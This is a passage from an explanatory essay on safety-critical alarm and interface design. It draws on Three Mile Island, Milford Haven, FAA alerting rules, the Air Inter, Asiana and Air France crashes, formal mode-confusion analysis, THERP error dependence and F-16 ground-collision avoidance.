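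A shift supervisor told the Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Lights that are always on give the operator no new information and make it harder to spot one that has just come on.

The operators needed to know that the cooling water was turning into steam. No instrument showed this directly, although separate ones showed the pressure and temperature. Water boils at about 340 degrees Celsius at 150 times atmospheric pressure but at about 287 degrees at 70 times, so water at 300 degrees is liquid at the higher pressure and boils at the lower one. The operators could use the two readings and a table to work out whether the water was boiling, but they had to think of doing so while alarms were sounding. A single alarm for boiling in the reactor would have been more useful than most of the hundred alarms they had.

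The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and the Commission agreed with other investigators that leaving it on would have kept the accident relatively insignificant. But it also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to learn from earlier accidents, and it did not accept that "operator error" was the fundamental cause. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had warned that operators in a similar incident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, but the warning led to no new instructions.

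That earlier incident makes me doubt that a quieter control room would have been enough. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned to expect a different kind of accident and might have misunderstood even a short list of alarms. Still, the Commission agreed unanimously that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room could have made the accident much easier to manage.

### Milford Haven

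On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms during the emergency made the operators' response less effective. The screens gave no overview of the process, so the operators had to work out the state of the plant from individual readings and alarms. Some of that information was wrong, as the control system showed one shut valve as open.

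The investigators also found that staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Without adding new screens, a plant could treat a flood of alarms that operators cannot follow as enough reason to shut down, just as the FAA told 737 pilots to put on their masks before working out what the horn meant. This rule works only where a shutdown is safe. The Three Mile Island reactor, for example, still needed cooling after it had shut down.

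### Ranking the alarms

The simplest way to help an overloaded operator is to show which alarms can wait. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to deal with each alarm, and ten arrive every minute for five minutes. By the end, the operator has dealt with ten and 40 are waiting. An operator who takes them in order will not finish the last one for another 20 minutes. But if one alarm in ten is urgent, the urgent ones arrive evenly, and the operator always takes them first, no urgent alarm waits more than 30 seconds.

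Labeling alarms by priority works only if few are labeled urgent. If half were labeled urgent, the operator would face five urgent alarms a minute and could deal with two. After five minutes, 15 urgent alarms would be waiting, and the last would wait seven and a half minutes. Engineers who each assign a high priority to their own equipment therefore make the label useless.

The American airliner rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires three classes of alert.

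| Class | When the crew must notice | When the crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Afterwards, if at all | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, though vibration can replace either. Advisories normally use only a visual message, placed where pilots look regularly. If visual work can keep pilots from hearing an alarm, a flashing light where they are already looking should help. A light outside their narrowed field of attention may not, even if it meets the requirement.

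The FAA also wants manufacturers to limit the use of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck for anything other than alerts, because crews who see these colours constantly may stop reacting to them. Exceptions include weather radar, where red marks storms that pilots should avoid.

### Which alert comes first?

*Flightcrew Alerting*, the FAA's advice on complying with the rule, adds a fourth group above the three classes. Time-critical warnings, such as those for approaching ground or a sudden change in the wind, come before other warnings, then cautions, then advisories. Each time-critical warning should have its own voice message or tone, and its own visual signal directly in front of each pilot, because a general light like the master caution in the Helios cockpit would take too long to interpret.

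The same fault may be more urgent near the ground than in cruise, so designers may need to move its alert into a higher class for some phases of flight. They may also need to rank alerts within a class, for example by putting terrain warnings ahead of others when the aircraft is close to terrain.

Sounds need stricter control than text, because a pilot can read down a list but cannot easily follow two voices. The FAA therefore recommends playing only one aural alert at a time. Suppose that the aircraft is sounding a caution about a generator when it detects rising ground ahead:

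1. The caution would normally finish before another sound began.
2. Because waiting could delay the pilots' response to the ground, the terrain warning interrupts it.
3. If the generator is still faulty when the terrain warning ends, the caution may sound again.

When several messages appear on the screen together, pilots must be able to tell which is the newest or most urgent. A designer can put that message at the top of its class. If alerts call up several checklists, the crew must also be able to see which one to do first.

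Engineers rank alerts by priority in advance, and their ranking could be wrong when an unusual combination of faults makes a normally minor alert the most important one. The FAA therefore advises manufacturers to evaluate alerts in combination as well as alone, with pilots of varied experience.

### How many alarms an hour?

Process plants have no direct equivalent of the airliner rule. Their main guides are EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a group of companies that run industrial plants; ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation; and IEC 62682, from the IEC. EEMUA first published its guide in 1999. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the fourth edition, released in late 2024, updates its terms to match the latest standards and adds material on remote sites.

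According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, all three documents give a maximum long-term average of 12 new alarms an hour. That is one every five minutes, or 144 in a 12-hour shift. At this rate, the first 100 alarms at Three Mile Island would have taken more than eight hours to arrive.

Emerson, which sells control systems, writes that the alarm-rate targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees that wrote the documents. These companies have seen many control rooms, so their experience is a reasonable starting point. But a company can notice that its operators are coping without knowing how many alarms they miss. It would be better to test operators in a simulator, varying the alarm rate and measuring how many important alarms they handle correctly and in time.

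A single target rate also doesn't account for how long each alarm takes to handle. The share of an operator's time spent on alarms is the number of alarms per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. At 12 alarms an hour, that share is a fifth if each alarm takes one minute, but all of the operator's time if each takes five.

A long-term average does not reveal a flood of alarms. A plant with 100 alarms in five minutes and another 100 spread over the rest of the day averages about eight an hour, well below the limit. A manager needs to look at the worst ten minutes as well as the average.

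The documents influence regulators despite their weak experimental basis. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the 2015 British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice and EEMUA 191 as a related document. It cites the third edition of EEMUA 191, although a fourth now exists.

### Grouping and suppression

Lowering the average alarm rate is mostly routine maintenance, such as fixing sensors and adjusting thresholds, but preventing an alarm flood requires deciding what the operator should see when many true alarms occur together.

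The FAA advises that a condition should not generate an alert if the crew does not need to know about it. For example, the failure of one sensor among several may not need an alert, but the failure of the only sensor does. The contents of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) separate alarms from alerts, events and prompts, so engineers have other ways to present information that does not need an urgent response.

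Grouping replaces several related alarms with one. In the boiler room, "feed pump stopped" and "feed flow low" could become "boiler feed failed". The caretaker can still open the message to see the individual readings. A good group covers one problem with one response. A group called "boiler fault" would be worse than the original list, because the caretaker would have to look up which fault it was.

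Suppression hides an alarm when another condition explains it. For example, the screen could follow this rule: if the burner is off, do not sound the alarms for low steam pressure, cool water, low laundry steam or cool radiators. With the group and this rule, the caretaker would have three messages instead of eight:

- boiler feed failed
- boiler water low
- feed tank about to overflow

Engineers can also mark the first alarm in a related series, which EEMUA calls a first-up alarm. This often helps operators find the cause, but not always, because a slow sensor may report the original fault after faster sensors have reported its effects.

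The FAA recommends inhibiting an alert (preventing it from appearing) when it would be unnecessary, when a single higher-level alert could replace separate alerts for several consequences of one fault, or when the distraction or the crew's response could be dangerous. For instance, an alert about a minor fault just before lift-off could lead a pilot to brake with too little runway left.

### When suppression hides the alarm that matters

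Suppose an engineer adds another rule to the boiler-room screen that silences the low-water alarm when the feed pump has stopped. The reasoning seems the same as before, since a stopped pump explains the low water. But the rule hides the only alarm that prompts the caretaker to shut off the burner, and low water is dangerous even when its cause is known. Before suppressing an alarm, a designer should check whether it calls for an action that the remaining alarms do not.

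Even the sensible rule can fail. If a steam pipe bursts after the caretaker shuts off the burner, the pressure will fall for a new reason, but the screen will treat the fall as a result of the first fault. One solution is to suppress the alarm only while the pressure falls at the expected rate. Another is to sound an alarm when an expected event does not happen, for example if the flame stays lit after someone presses the stop button.

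A suppression rule also depends on the sensor that triggers it. If that sensor wrongly reports that the burner is off, the rule will hide four alarms that may be real. At the Milford Haven refinery, the control system showed a shut valve as open, so a suppression rule based on that valve's position could have made the same kind of error. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider whether a single failure could disable both a system and the alert that reports its failure. The same check should cover any sensor that can silence an alarm.

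Airliner manufacturers should document analyses and tests showing that delaying or inhibiting alerts does not reduce safety. If pilots clear a message themselves while the fault continues, they should be able to recall it, and the display or their normal procedures should remind them that stored messages exist. When the fault ends, the message must disappear.

The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main way to suppress a false alert. In 2001, a Norwegian 737 crew pulled a breaker and cut off a genuine cabin-pressure warning.

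Process plants have similar tools. Operators can often shelve an alarm (hide it temporarily), and the EEMUA guide covers the display of shelved and suppressed alarms and a full alarm list. The guide also has a class of "highly managed" alarms, which includes those that serve as a layer of protection against an accident. The boiler room's low-water alarm would be a good candidate for this class, and a sensible policy would forbid suppressing it automatically.

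Engineers can test a plant's rules for hiding alarms by replaying the alarms from past incidents and checking each one the rules would have hidden. This will find mistakes in how the rules handle faults that have already happened. For new combinations of faults, engineers have to work through the possible failures or stage them in a simulator, and they will not think of them all.

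## How does a mistaken belief about the system's mode lead to the wrong response?

A rule that suppresses the steam-pressure alarm when the boiler's burner is off changes what the alarm's silence means. While the burner is lit, silence indicates that the pressure is normal, but once the burner is off, silence gives the caretaker no information about the pressure. If he mistakenly believes the burner is still lit, he may take the silence to mean that the pressure is normal when it is not.

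A mode is a state of the system that determines what an input or signal means. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player, but turns off the television because the remote is in television mode. A warning's meaning can also depend on the mode. The meaning of the Helios horn, for example, depended on whether the aircraft was flying. The mode can also determine whether an AI agent asks permission before acting.

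The mix-up with the remote is one of Norman's mode errors. Mode confusion means acting as if the system were in a different mode, which includes doing nothing in the belief that the machine is handling the problem. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the book *Behind Human Error*, treats a mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine. It occurs only when the person loses track of the mode and the machine interprets the same input differently in different modes.

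### Modes that change by themselves

A simple device changes mode only when someone operates a control, so a person who remembers operating it can work out the mode without looking at a display.

Automated systems also change mode by themselves, for example when they reach a target or detect a fault. Remembering their own actions then does little to help operators know which mode the system is in. Sarter and Woods studied airline pilots and their automation in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). They explained that a more flexible system requires its operator to know more about how it works and to keep track of its mode and what it is doing. They also argued that the growing autonomy of these systems has created new kinds of mode problem.

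An operator's action sometimes changes the system's mode as a side effect. The operator remembers the action but may not know that it also changed the mode.

### Air Inter 148: the same digits in two modes

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain during a night approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) found that the aircraft had descended at 3,300 feet per minute, when about 800 would have been normal.

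The pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees, using flight path angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, using vertical speed mode. Both modes used the same knob and window, and a separate push-button switched between them. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so the two settings looked much alike, according to FAA's *Airbus A320-111*. During the approach, the captain had announced a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

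The difference between the two settings follows from trigonometry. The aircraft began its descent at about 180 knots, or 18,230 feet per minute. Ignoring wind, its descent rate is its forward speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle:

18,230 × tan 3.3° ≈ 1,050 feet per minute.

If the pilot selects a rate instead, the angle is

arctan(3,300 / 18,230) ≈ 10.3°.

| Autopilot mode | Window in 1992 | Descent rate at 180 knots | Descent angle |
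|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | −3.3 | 1,050 feet per minute | 3.3° |
| Vertical speed | −33 | 3,300 feet per minute | 10.3° |

The normal rate of 800 feet per minute is lower than 1,050 because it is for a slower approach, about 137 knots at 3.3 degrees.

Small letters in the window showed which mode was active, but the digits were three times as large. A second push-button, identical to the one that changed the mode, sat next to the knob and switched the altitude display between feet and metres. A pilot could therefore forget to change the mode, or press the wrong button and believe he had changed it.

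### What the investigators established

The investigators established the descent rate and concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. They could not establish why, because the flight recorder did not store what the pilots selected on the panel or what their screens displayed. They considered two explanations "quite probable":

- The captain believed he was in flight path angle mode and selected 3.3 degrees.
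- He knew he was in vertical speed mode but set the digits from memory, without thinking about what they meant in that mode.

Only the first is mode confusion, because in the second the captain knew the mode and made a slip. The investigators also considered a fault in the autopilot's control panel, which they called very improbable but could not rule out. According to the FAA's account, the investigators judged a mistaken selection "highly probable", which is stronger than their own wording.

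They found no proof that the layout of the controls alone had caused the crew's error or kept the crew from noticing it. But they concluded that the design made this sort of confusion more likely, particularly when a crew was busy. These pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on the type, and had just had to change their planned approach.

Whatever the original error was, the pilots had almost a minute to discover it. About 40 seconds before impact, the vertical speed indicator should have turned amber, with its needle at the end of the scale. Twelve seconds later the captain noticed the aircraft was too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it was accelerating. Sixteen seconds before impact he remarked that they would have to watch the descent, but the co-pilot was telling him about their sideways position. The air traffic controller's directions had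 left the aircraft off the approach track, and both pilots were concentrating on getting back to it.

### Do pilots check the mode display?

Airbus intended pilots to check every selection on the screen directly in front of them. The top of this screen shows the autopilot's active modes, and a white box surrounds a new mode for ten seconds. According to the investigators, a pilot can read the label only when looking within about 2 degrees of it. The box can attract attention at a slightly wider angle, but a pilot studying the navigation screen may miss it.

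The screen did not show the selected vertical speed or descent angle, so a pilot who followed the instruction to check selections there could check the mode but not the number.

Air Inter also required pilots to call out mode changes. The crew left out many of these calls, and the investigators found signs that the airline's pilots generally became laxer about them after training. From reported incidents, the investigators estimated that crews selected the wrong vertical mode or value and failed to notice for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown about 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, so that rate would imply about 14 such errors. The true number could be higher, since some crews did not report similar incidents to their airline or the authorities.

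At least two earlier incidents closely matched one of the likely explanations for the crash. They had happened in different countries, and neither the manufacturer nor the authorities that certified the aircraft knew about them.

These findings suggest that pilots often fail to use the mode display, but do not show where they were looking. A pilot may look at a label without taking in what it means. If so, making the label larger would help less than showing what the aircraft is about to do.

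### Asiana 214: a mode that left the speed uncontrolled

On 6 July 2013, three pilots on Asiana Airlines Flight 214 missed a mode change during the approach to San Francisco, and their Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. The sequence, as the NTSB reconstructed it, was:

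1. He selected a mode called flight level change speed. The aircraft was below the altitude set on the autopilot, so it started to climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. Pulling back the levers caused the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine thrust, to switch to a mode called HOLD. In this mode it does not control airspeed.
4. He lowered the nose to descend faster.

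The pilot intended to move the levers but not to disable speed control. Neither he nor the two other pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD, according to the NTSB. The aircraft reached the correct glidepath at about 500 feet and then sank below it with the engines still idling. The monitoring pilot called out "speed" only at 90 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 110 knots.

The autothrottle also returns to controlling speed when the autopilot and both flight directors are off. A flight director displays steering guidance, and each pilot has a switch for one. Some pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The NTSB found no mention of this practice in the 777's manuals. On Flight 214, the two flight directors were never off at the same time, so speed control did not return.

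The crew's mode error was mostly an omission. In HOLD, they had to manage the speed themselves, but they acted as if the autothrottle were doing it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB included the unintended loss of automatic speed control in the probable cause, and listed the system's complexity and poor documentation among the contributing factors. But the NTSB also blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, monitoring the speed inadequately and abandoning the landing too late. A pilot who had watched the airspeed could have added thrust without knowing anything about HOLD.

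### Air France 447: a warning that stopped when the danger got worse

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its airspeed probes had given false readings, and the autopilot had disconnected. The flight controls had switched automatically to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. One co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled.

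The angle at which an aircraft's wings meet the air is called the angle of attack. When it is too steep, the wings lose much of their lift and the aircraft stalls. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330 sounded a stall warning when this angle was too great, but its systems ignored the angle when the measured speed was below 60 knots, according to ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*. One reason for such a cut-off is that sensors relying on moving air to measure an angle are less dependable when there is little airflow. The designers presumably did not expect an airliner to fly that slowly.

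| Stage | Angle of attack | Measured speed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lasting warning began | Just under 5° | Above 60 knots | Silent |
| At the top of the climb | 16° | About 185 knots | Sounding |
| Falling, with the nose held up | Over 40° | Below 60 knots | Silent |
| After the pilot lowered the nose | Still above 35° | Above 60 knots | Sounding again |

Silence could therefore mean either that the aircraft was flying normally or that it was so badly stalled that the system had rejected the measurements. The warning also returned when the pilot began to correct the stall by lowering the nose, because this raised the measured speed above the cut-off and restored the angle measurement. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall.

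The captain had been resting and returned to the cockpit just before the warning first stopped, after it had sounded continuously for almost a minute. He therefore had to diagnose the problem without it from that point.

Nobody knows whether the reversal misled the crew. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that the pilots never mentioned it. The reversal cannot explain why they failed to respond during those 54 seconds. They may not have noticed the sound, for the reasons that the studies of overloaded pilots suggest. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that they may instead have thought the warning was false, or taken the shaking of the aircraft as a sign that it was flying too fast. The design removed a cue that could have corrected any of these errors, and then gave misleading feedback on the first attempt to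 recover.

French investigators recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds, according to Flying's *The Final Chapter*. The warning could continue after the measurements became invalid, until a valid reading showed that the aircraft had recovered, but a faulty sensor could then cause a false alarm that would not stop. A separate message that the stall warning was unavailable would avoid this, but the crew would have to read and understand it during an emergency.

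### Finding hidden modes with a formal model

Engineers can search for some of these problems before they build anything. The human-factors researcher Asaf Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann developed a way to compare a machine with its user's understanding of it. They represented each as a state machine, a list of possible states and the events that cause changes between them. An engineer then looks for states that the user needs to tell apart but that look the same on the display.

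Suppose the hotel installs a cut-out that automatically shuts off the burner when the boiler's water is low. A button turns the cut-out on or off, but the panel shows only whether the burner is lit. This gives four states:

| State | Burner | Cut-out | Panel | Correct response to the low-water alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lit | On | "Burner on" | Check that the burner shuts off |
| B | Lit | Off | "Burner on" | Press the stop button immediately |
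| C | Off | On | "Burner off" | Leave the burner off |
| D | Off | Off | "Burner off" | Leave the burner off |

The start button changes C to A and D to B, and the stop button does the reverse. The caretaker does not know about one other event, in which a brief power cut turns the cut-out off. This changes A to B, or C to D, without changing the panel.

The engineer now runs the machine and the caretaker's mental model side by side:

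1. Both begin in C, with the burner off and the cut-out on.
2. The caretaker presses start, and both move to A.
3. The lights flicker. The machine moves to B, but the mental model stays in A.
4. The water runs low. The caretaker waits for the cut-out to shut off the burner, and the burner stays lit.

Until the power cut, he could keep track of the cut-out by remembering what he had pressed. The automatic change made his memory wrong and gave him no reason to check it.

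In general, let *d*(*s*) be what the display shows in state *s*, and *r*(*s*) the correct response. The design has a problem if the machine can reach two states, *s* and *t*, for which

*d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*) but *r*(*s*) ≠ *r*(*t*),

and the user has no other reliable way to tell them apart. Four states form six pairs. The panel distinguishes four of these pairs but not A from B, or C from D. A and B fail the test because they require different responses.

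C and D require the same response for now, but the difference between them still matters because pressing start leads to A from C and to B from D. If the panel does not distinguish them, the caretaker cannot predict whether the cut-out will protect the boiler once it is running. Designers can safely combine two states on a display only if both require the same response and the same later events can never lead from them to states that require different responses.

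A real autopilot has far too many states to check by hand, since even 100 states form 4,950 pairs. The computer scientist John Rushby showed that engineers could automate this work with a model checker, a program that explores every combination of states that the machine and the pilot's mental model can reach.

The method can also suggest repairs. A lamp showing whether the cut-out is on would let the caretaker tell A from B and C from D. Alternatively, the hotel could tell him to press stop whenever he hears the low-water alarm. His response would then be the same in A and B, so he would not need to know which state the machine was in, just as the oxygen-mask rule for 737 pilots did not require them to identify the horn.

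But a display can pass this test and still confuse people. The A320's window showed a decimal point and different letters in the two modes, so a model checker would treat them as distinguishable. Someone still has to test whether a busy pilot can tell −33 from −3.3. The engineer also needs to know what users believe, which may differ from the manual and from one person to another. *Modes in human-automation interaction* (Degani and Kirlik, 1995) drew on a field study of how pilots, controllers and technicians switch modes, and its model included the person, the machine and the operating environment.

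### Removing modes and showing what the machine is doing

The simplest remedy is to have fewer modes. Aviation Today reports that some people, including pilots, threw away their universal remotes and went back to a separate remote for each device. Before the Strasbourg accident, at least one airline had banned its crews from using the A320's flight path angle mode to avoid paying for the additional training.

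Removing a mode also takes away a function that operators may need. Without flight path angle mode, for example, pilots have to convert the angle into a descent rate themselves, and the correct rate changes with speed. Removing a mode may therefore replace mode errors with arithmetic errors. The best modes to remove are ones that operators rarely use and can easily do without.

After the accident, Airbus changed the A320's window to show −3300 instead of −33. This was a good change because it addressed both likely explanations. A pilot who had selected the wrong mode would see an unexpected four-digit number, and so would one who had set the right digits in the wrong units. Pilots don't have to remember anything about modes to notice the number, but they still have to look at the window. The FAA gives no figures for how often crews confused the two settings afterwards.

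The investigators also recommended giving pilots a better picture of their vertical path. The A320's navigation screen showed the aircraft's position on a map but had no side view of its descent and the ground ahead. Such a view could reveal a dangerous descent whether the cause was the wrong mode, the wrong number or a fault. But a display helps only if pilots look at it. The vertical speed indicator on Flight 148 and the airspeed display on Flight 214 both showed that something was wrong.

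### Announcing changes and warning about the danger itself

A system can signal when it changes mode. The white box on the A320 does this visually, and a sound could alert a pilot who is looking elsewhere. But most mode changes are routine, so a sound for every change would create many nuisance alarms. It would make more sense to reserve sounds for unexpected changes that remove a protection, such as the loss of automatic speed control during a landing.

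Noticing the announcement of a mode change may not be enough to prevent the wrong response. About 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the pilot who was not flying began reading out that they had lost the speed readings and the controls had changed mode, but the other pilot kept pulling the nose up. The most important consequence of the new mode, that the aircraft can now stall, is not clear from its name, "alternate law". With a message such as "stall protection lost", the crew would at least have less to work out.

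The remaining option is a warning that means the same thing in every mode. For example, a ground proximity warning system (GPWS) sounds when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground or approaching it too fast. The pilot can respond without knowing which autopilot mode caused the descent. In some incidents, A320 crews who had confused their modes discovered the error only when this alarm sounded or they saw the ground.

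American airlines installed the system between 1974 and 1976. According to the FAA, their crews had flown controllable aircraft into the ground an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975. There were no such accidents in 1975 and one in 1978, and after that they occurred only in 1985 and 1989. Other improvements, including changes to air traffic procedures, may have contributed, but the fall was large and persistent.

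Air Inter had not fitted the system to the A320 that crashed. French law did not require it, and the number of nuisance alarms in 1970s trials had put the airline off. The investigators thought the crew, given suitable procedures, would very probably have responded to the system, but they did not conclude that it would have prevented the accident. Within weeks of the crash, they recommended making it compulsory, and Air Inter equipped its entire fleet that year.

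## How can a system stay safe when someone misreads a warning?

A ground proximity warning means the same thing in every autopilot mode, but it works only if the pilot hears it and pulls up. An error-tolerant design also has to keep the aircraft safe when the pilot doesn't respond that way.

A misread signal rarely causes an accident alone. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes early cases in which pilots misread instruments or moved the wrong control, and notes that these errors usually led to disasters or near misses only in combination with other factors. Reason compared a system's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A designer can therefore add a safeguard that works after someone misreads a warning, provided that it has different weaknesses from the other safeguards.

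### Catching an error before it does harm

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied control rooms, wanted designers to prevent errors and also help people recover from them. In *Coping with human errors through system design*, he and Vicente argue that training and better interfaces cannot eliminate all errors, because some come from the same adaptation that lets people learn. One of Norman's 1983 design rules, which appear in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, is to make a system insensitive to the errors that people will inevitably make.

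One way is to show operators the system's actual state. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and the control panel had a light for that valve. The University of Alberta's *Human Error*, a set of course notes, explains that an unlit light meant the valve had no power, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. A sensor on the valve would have shown them its real position, and American regulators required plants to fit one after the accident.

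A design can also reveal an error by its effects. An anaesthetist trying to put a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe can easily slide it into the gullet instead. A capnograph charts the carbon dioxide in each breath that comes back up the tube. If the tube is in the gullet, the trace soon goes flat, even if the anaesthetist believes they saw the tube enter the windpipe.

The same procedure leaves time to correct a mistake. Before the anaesthetist stops the patient's breathing, the patient breathes pure oxygen for a few minutes. A healthy adult can then usually go several minutes, instead of one or two, without a breath before running short of oxygen. That is long enough to notice the flat trace, take the tube out and try again.

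Designers can make some actions reversible. When someone deletes a file, most computers move it to a bin, so the person can retrieve it if they discover the error later.

For irreversible actions, designers use a forcing function, which blocks a step until the person meets a condition. Some cash machines, for example, release the money only after customers take their card. On many airliners, a latch stops pilots from raising the landing gear while the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. The latch relies on a sensor, so pilots also have an override in case the sensor fails and the latch holds the gear down after take-off.

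As a last resort, a system can fall back to a safe state when nobody responds. On British railways, the Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab as a train approaches a signal at caution or danger. If the driver does not press a button within a few seconds, the system applies the brakes. This protects a train whose driver has fainted, but not one whose driver presses the button out of habit and carries on. Britain later added a system that brakes a train that passes certain red signals, even if the driver has pressed the button.

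### When the second check fails too

Suppose the caretaker has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking the low-water alarm for the tank alarm. The hotel asks the night porter to check, and he is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the two errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent of cases.

The two men's errors are independent if the porter is just as accurate when the caretaker misreads the alarm as when the caretaker reads it correctly. That is unlikely, because both hear the same beep in the same noisy basement, and the porter may ask the caretaker which alarm it is.

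Nuclear engineers have a method for adjusting such estimates, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five equations are all versions of one formula. If *p* is the chance that the second check fails on its own, the chance that it fails after the first has failed is

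*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*,

where *a* is the degree of dependence. For moderate dependence *a* is 1/7, which gives (1 + 6*p*)/7.

| Dependence | *a* | Porter fails after the caretaker has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Low | 1/20 | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| High | 1/2 | 52.5% | 5.3% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

With moderate dependence, the two men fail together almost four times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. Training the porter to cut his error rate from 5 to 1 per cent would lower the combined figure only from 1.9 to 1.5 per cent. Reducing the dependence from moderate to low would lower it to 1.0 per cent, even if his own error rate stayed at 5 per cent. The hotel could do that by sending him to read the water gauge before he speaks to the caretaker.

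Yang and Park report that THERP's weights have no documented technical basis and that engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades, although the THERP handbook recommended revising them. They tried to estimate the real values from student operators who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated a degree of dependence between 20 and 100 per cent, mostly well above THERP's "moderate" level of about 14 per cent.

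These estimates are probably too high. Each one comes from only one or two students who failed both actions. Yang and Park also assumed that a student would fail an action on its own 0.1 per cent of the time, although the students failed the earlier action of each pair in 6 to 33 per cent of trials. Some of the apparent dependence may therefore reflect the difficulty of the two tasks. But the results give no reason to assume that the failures are independent.

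THERP treats dependence as one error making another more likely. Boring, a researcher at Idaho National Laboratory, instead attributes it to conditions that affect both actions. Fatigue or poor lighting, for instance, could mislead both the caretaker and the porter even if they never spoke. On this view, a second person is a weak safeguard unless they work under at least some different conditions.

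### Two displays with one source

Equipment can have the same problem. If the boiler's alarm and its automatic cut-out share a float, limescale on that float disables both. If two displays each fail independently on 1 per cent of flights, both fail on one flight in 10,000. If they also share a sensor that fails on one flight in 1,000, the pilot loses both about 11 times as often, and improving the displays will barely help.

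On the night of 8 December 2020, an F-16 pilot in Michigan noticed his satellite navigation was not working. The unit that received satellite signals also measured the aircraft's motion and supplied his two main flight displays. He tried to realign it in flight, which meant turning it off, and told his wingman that the horizon line had disappeared from the display in front of him. He then flew into cloud, became disoriented and crashed. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) gives the cause as his failure to recover from the disorientation, and lists fixation and the degraded satellite system as contributing factors. A standby instrument could still show him which way was up, but he had to look away from his usual displays to see it.

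The written warnings also had a gap. The aircraft's manuals warned against attempting the realignment without satellite signals, but the realignment checklist that the pilot carried omitted this warning. A note in a separate checklist included it, but nothing in his situation would have led him to consult that checklist.

A similar unit failed on an F-16 near Kunsan, South Korea, in December 2023. According to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*, the pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments together in bad weather. In Taiwan, an upgrade to older F-16s replaced three separate units with one computer. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that a pilot who vanished on a night flight in January 2026 had said a fault in this computer kept him from seeing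 his flight path or altitude.

Two checks can also fail together if they rely on the same assumption. The Helios crew's three checks of the pressure selector all depended on the same two people, who had no reason to expect the selector to be in the wrong position. A more independent check would use different evidence, such as the cabin altitude during the climb.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

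Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target, or because a hard turn has made them faint. DefenceTalk, a military news site, reports 34 such accidents involving US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

Warnings had not solved the problem. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that they are prone to false alarms, that a pilot who has fainted cannot respond, and that others may misread the warning or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre. In 2014 the Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which works as follows:

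1. A program predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
2. If a collision is imminent, the autopilot takes control at the last moment.
3. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
4. When the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

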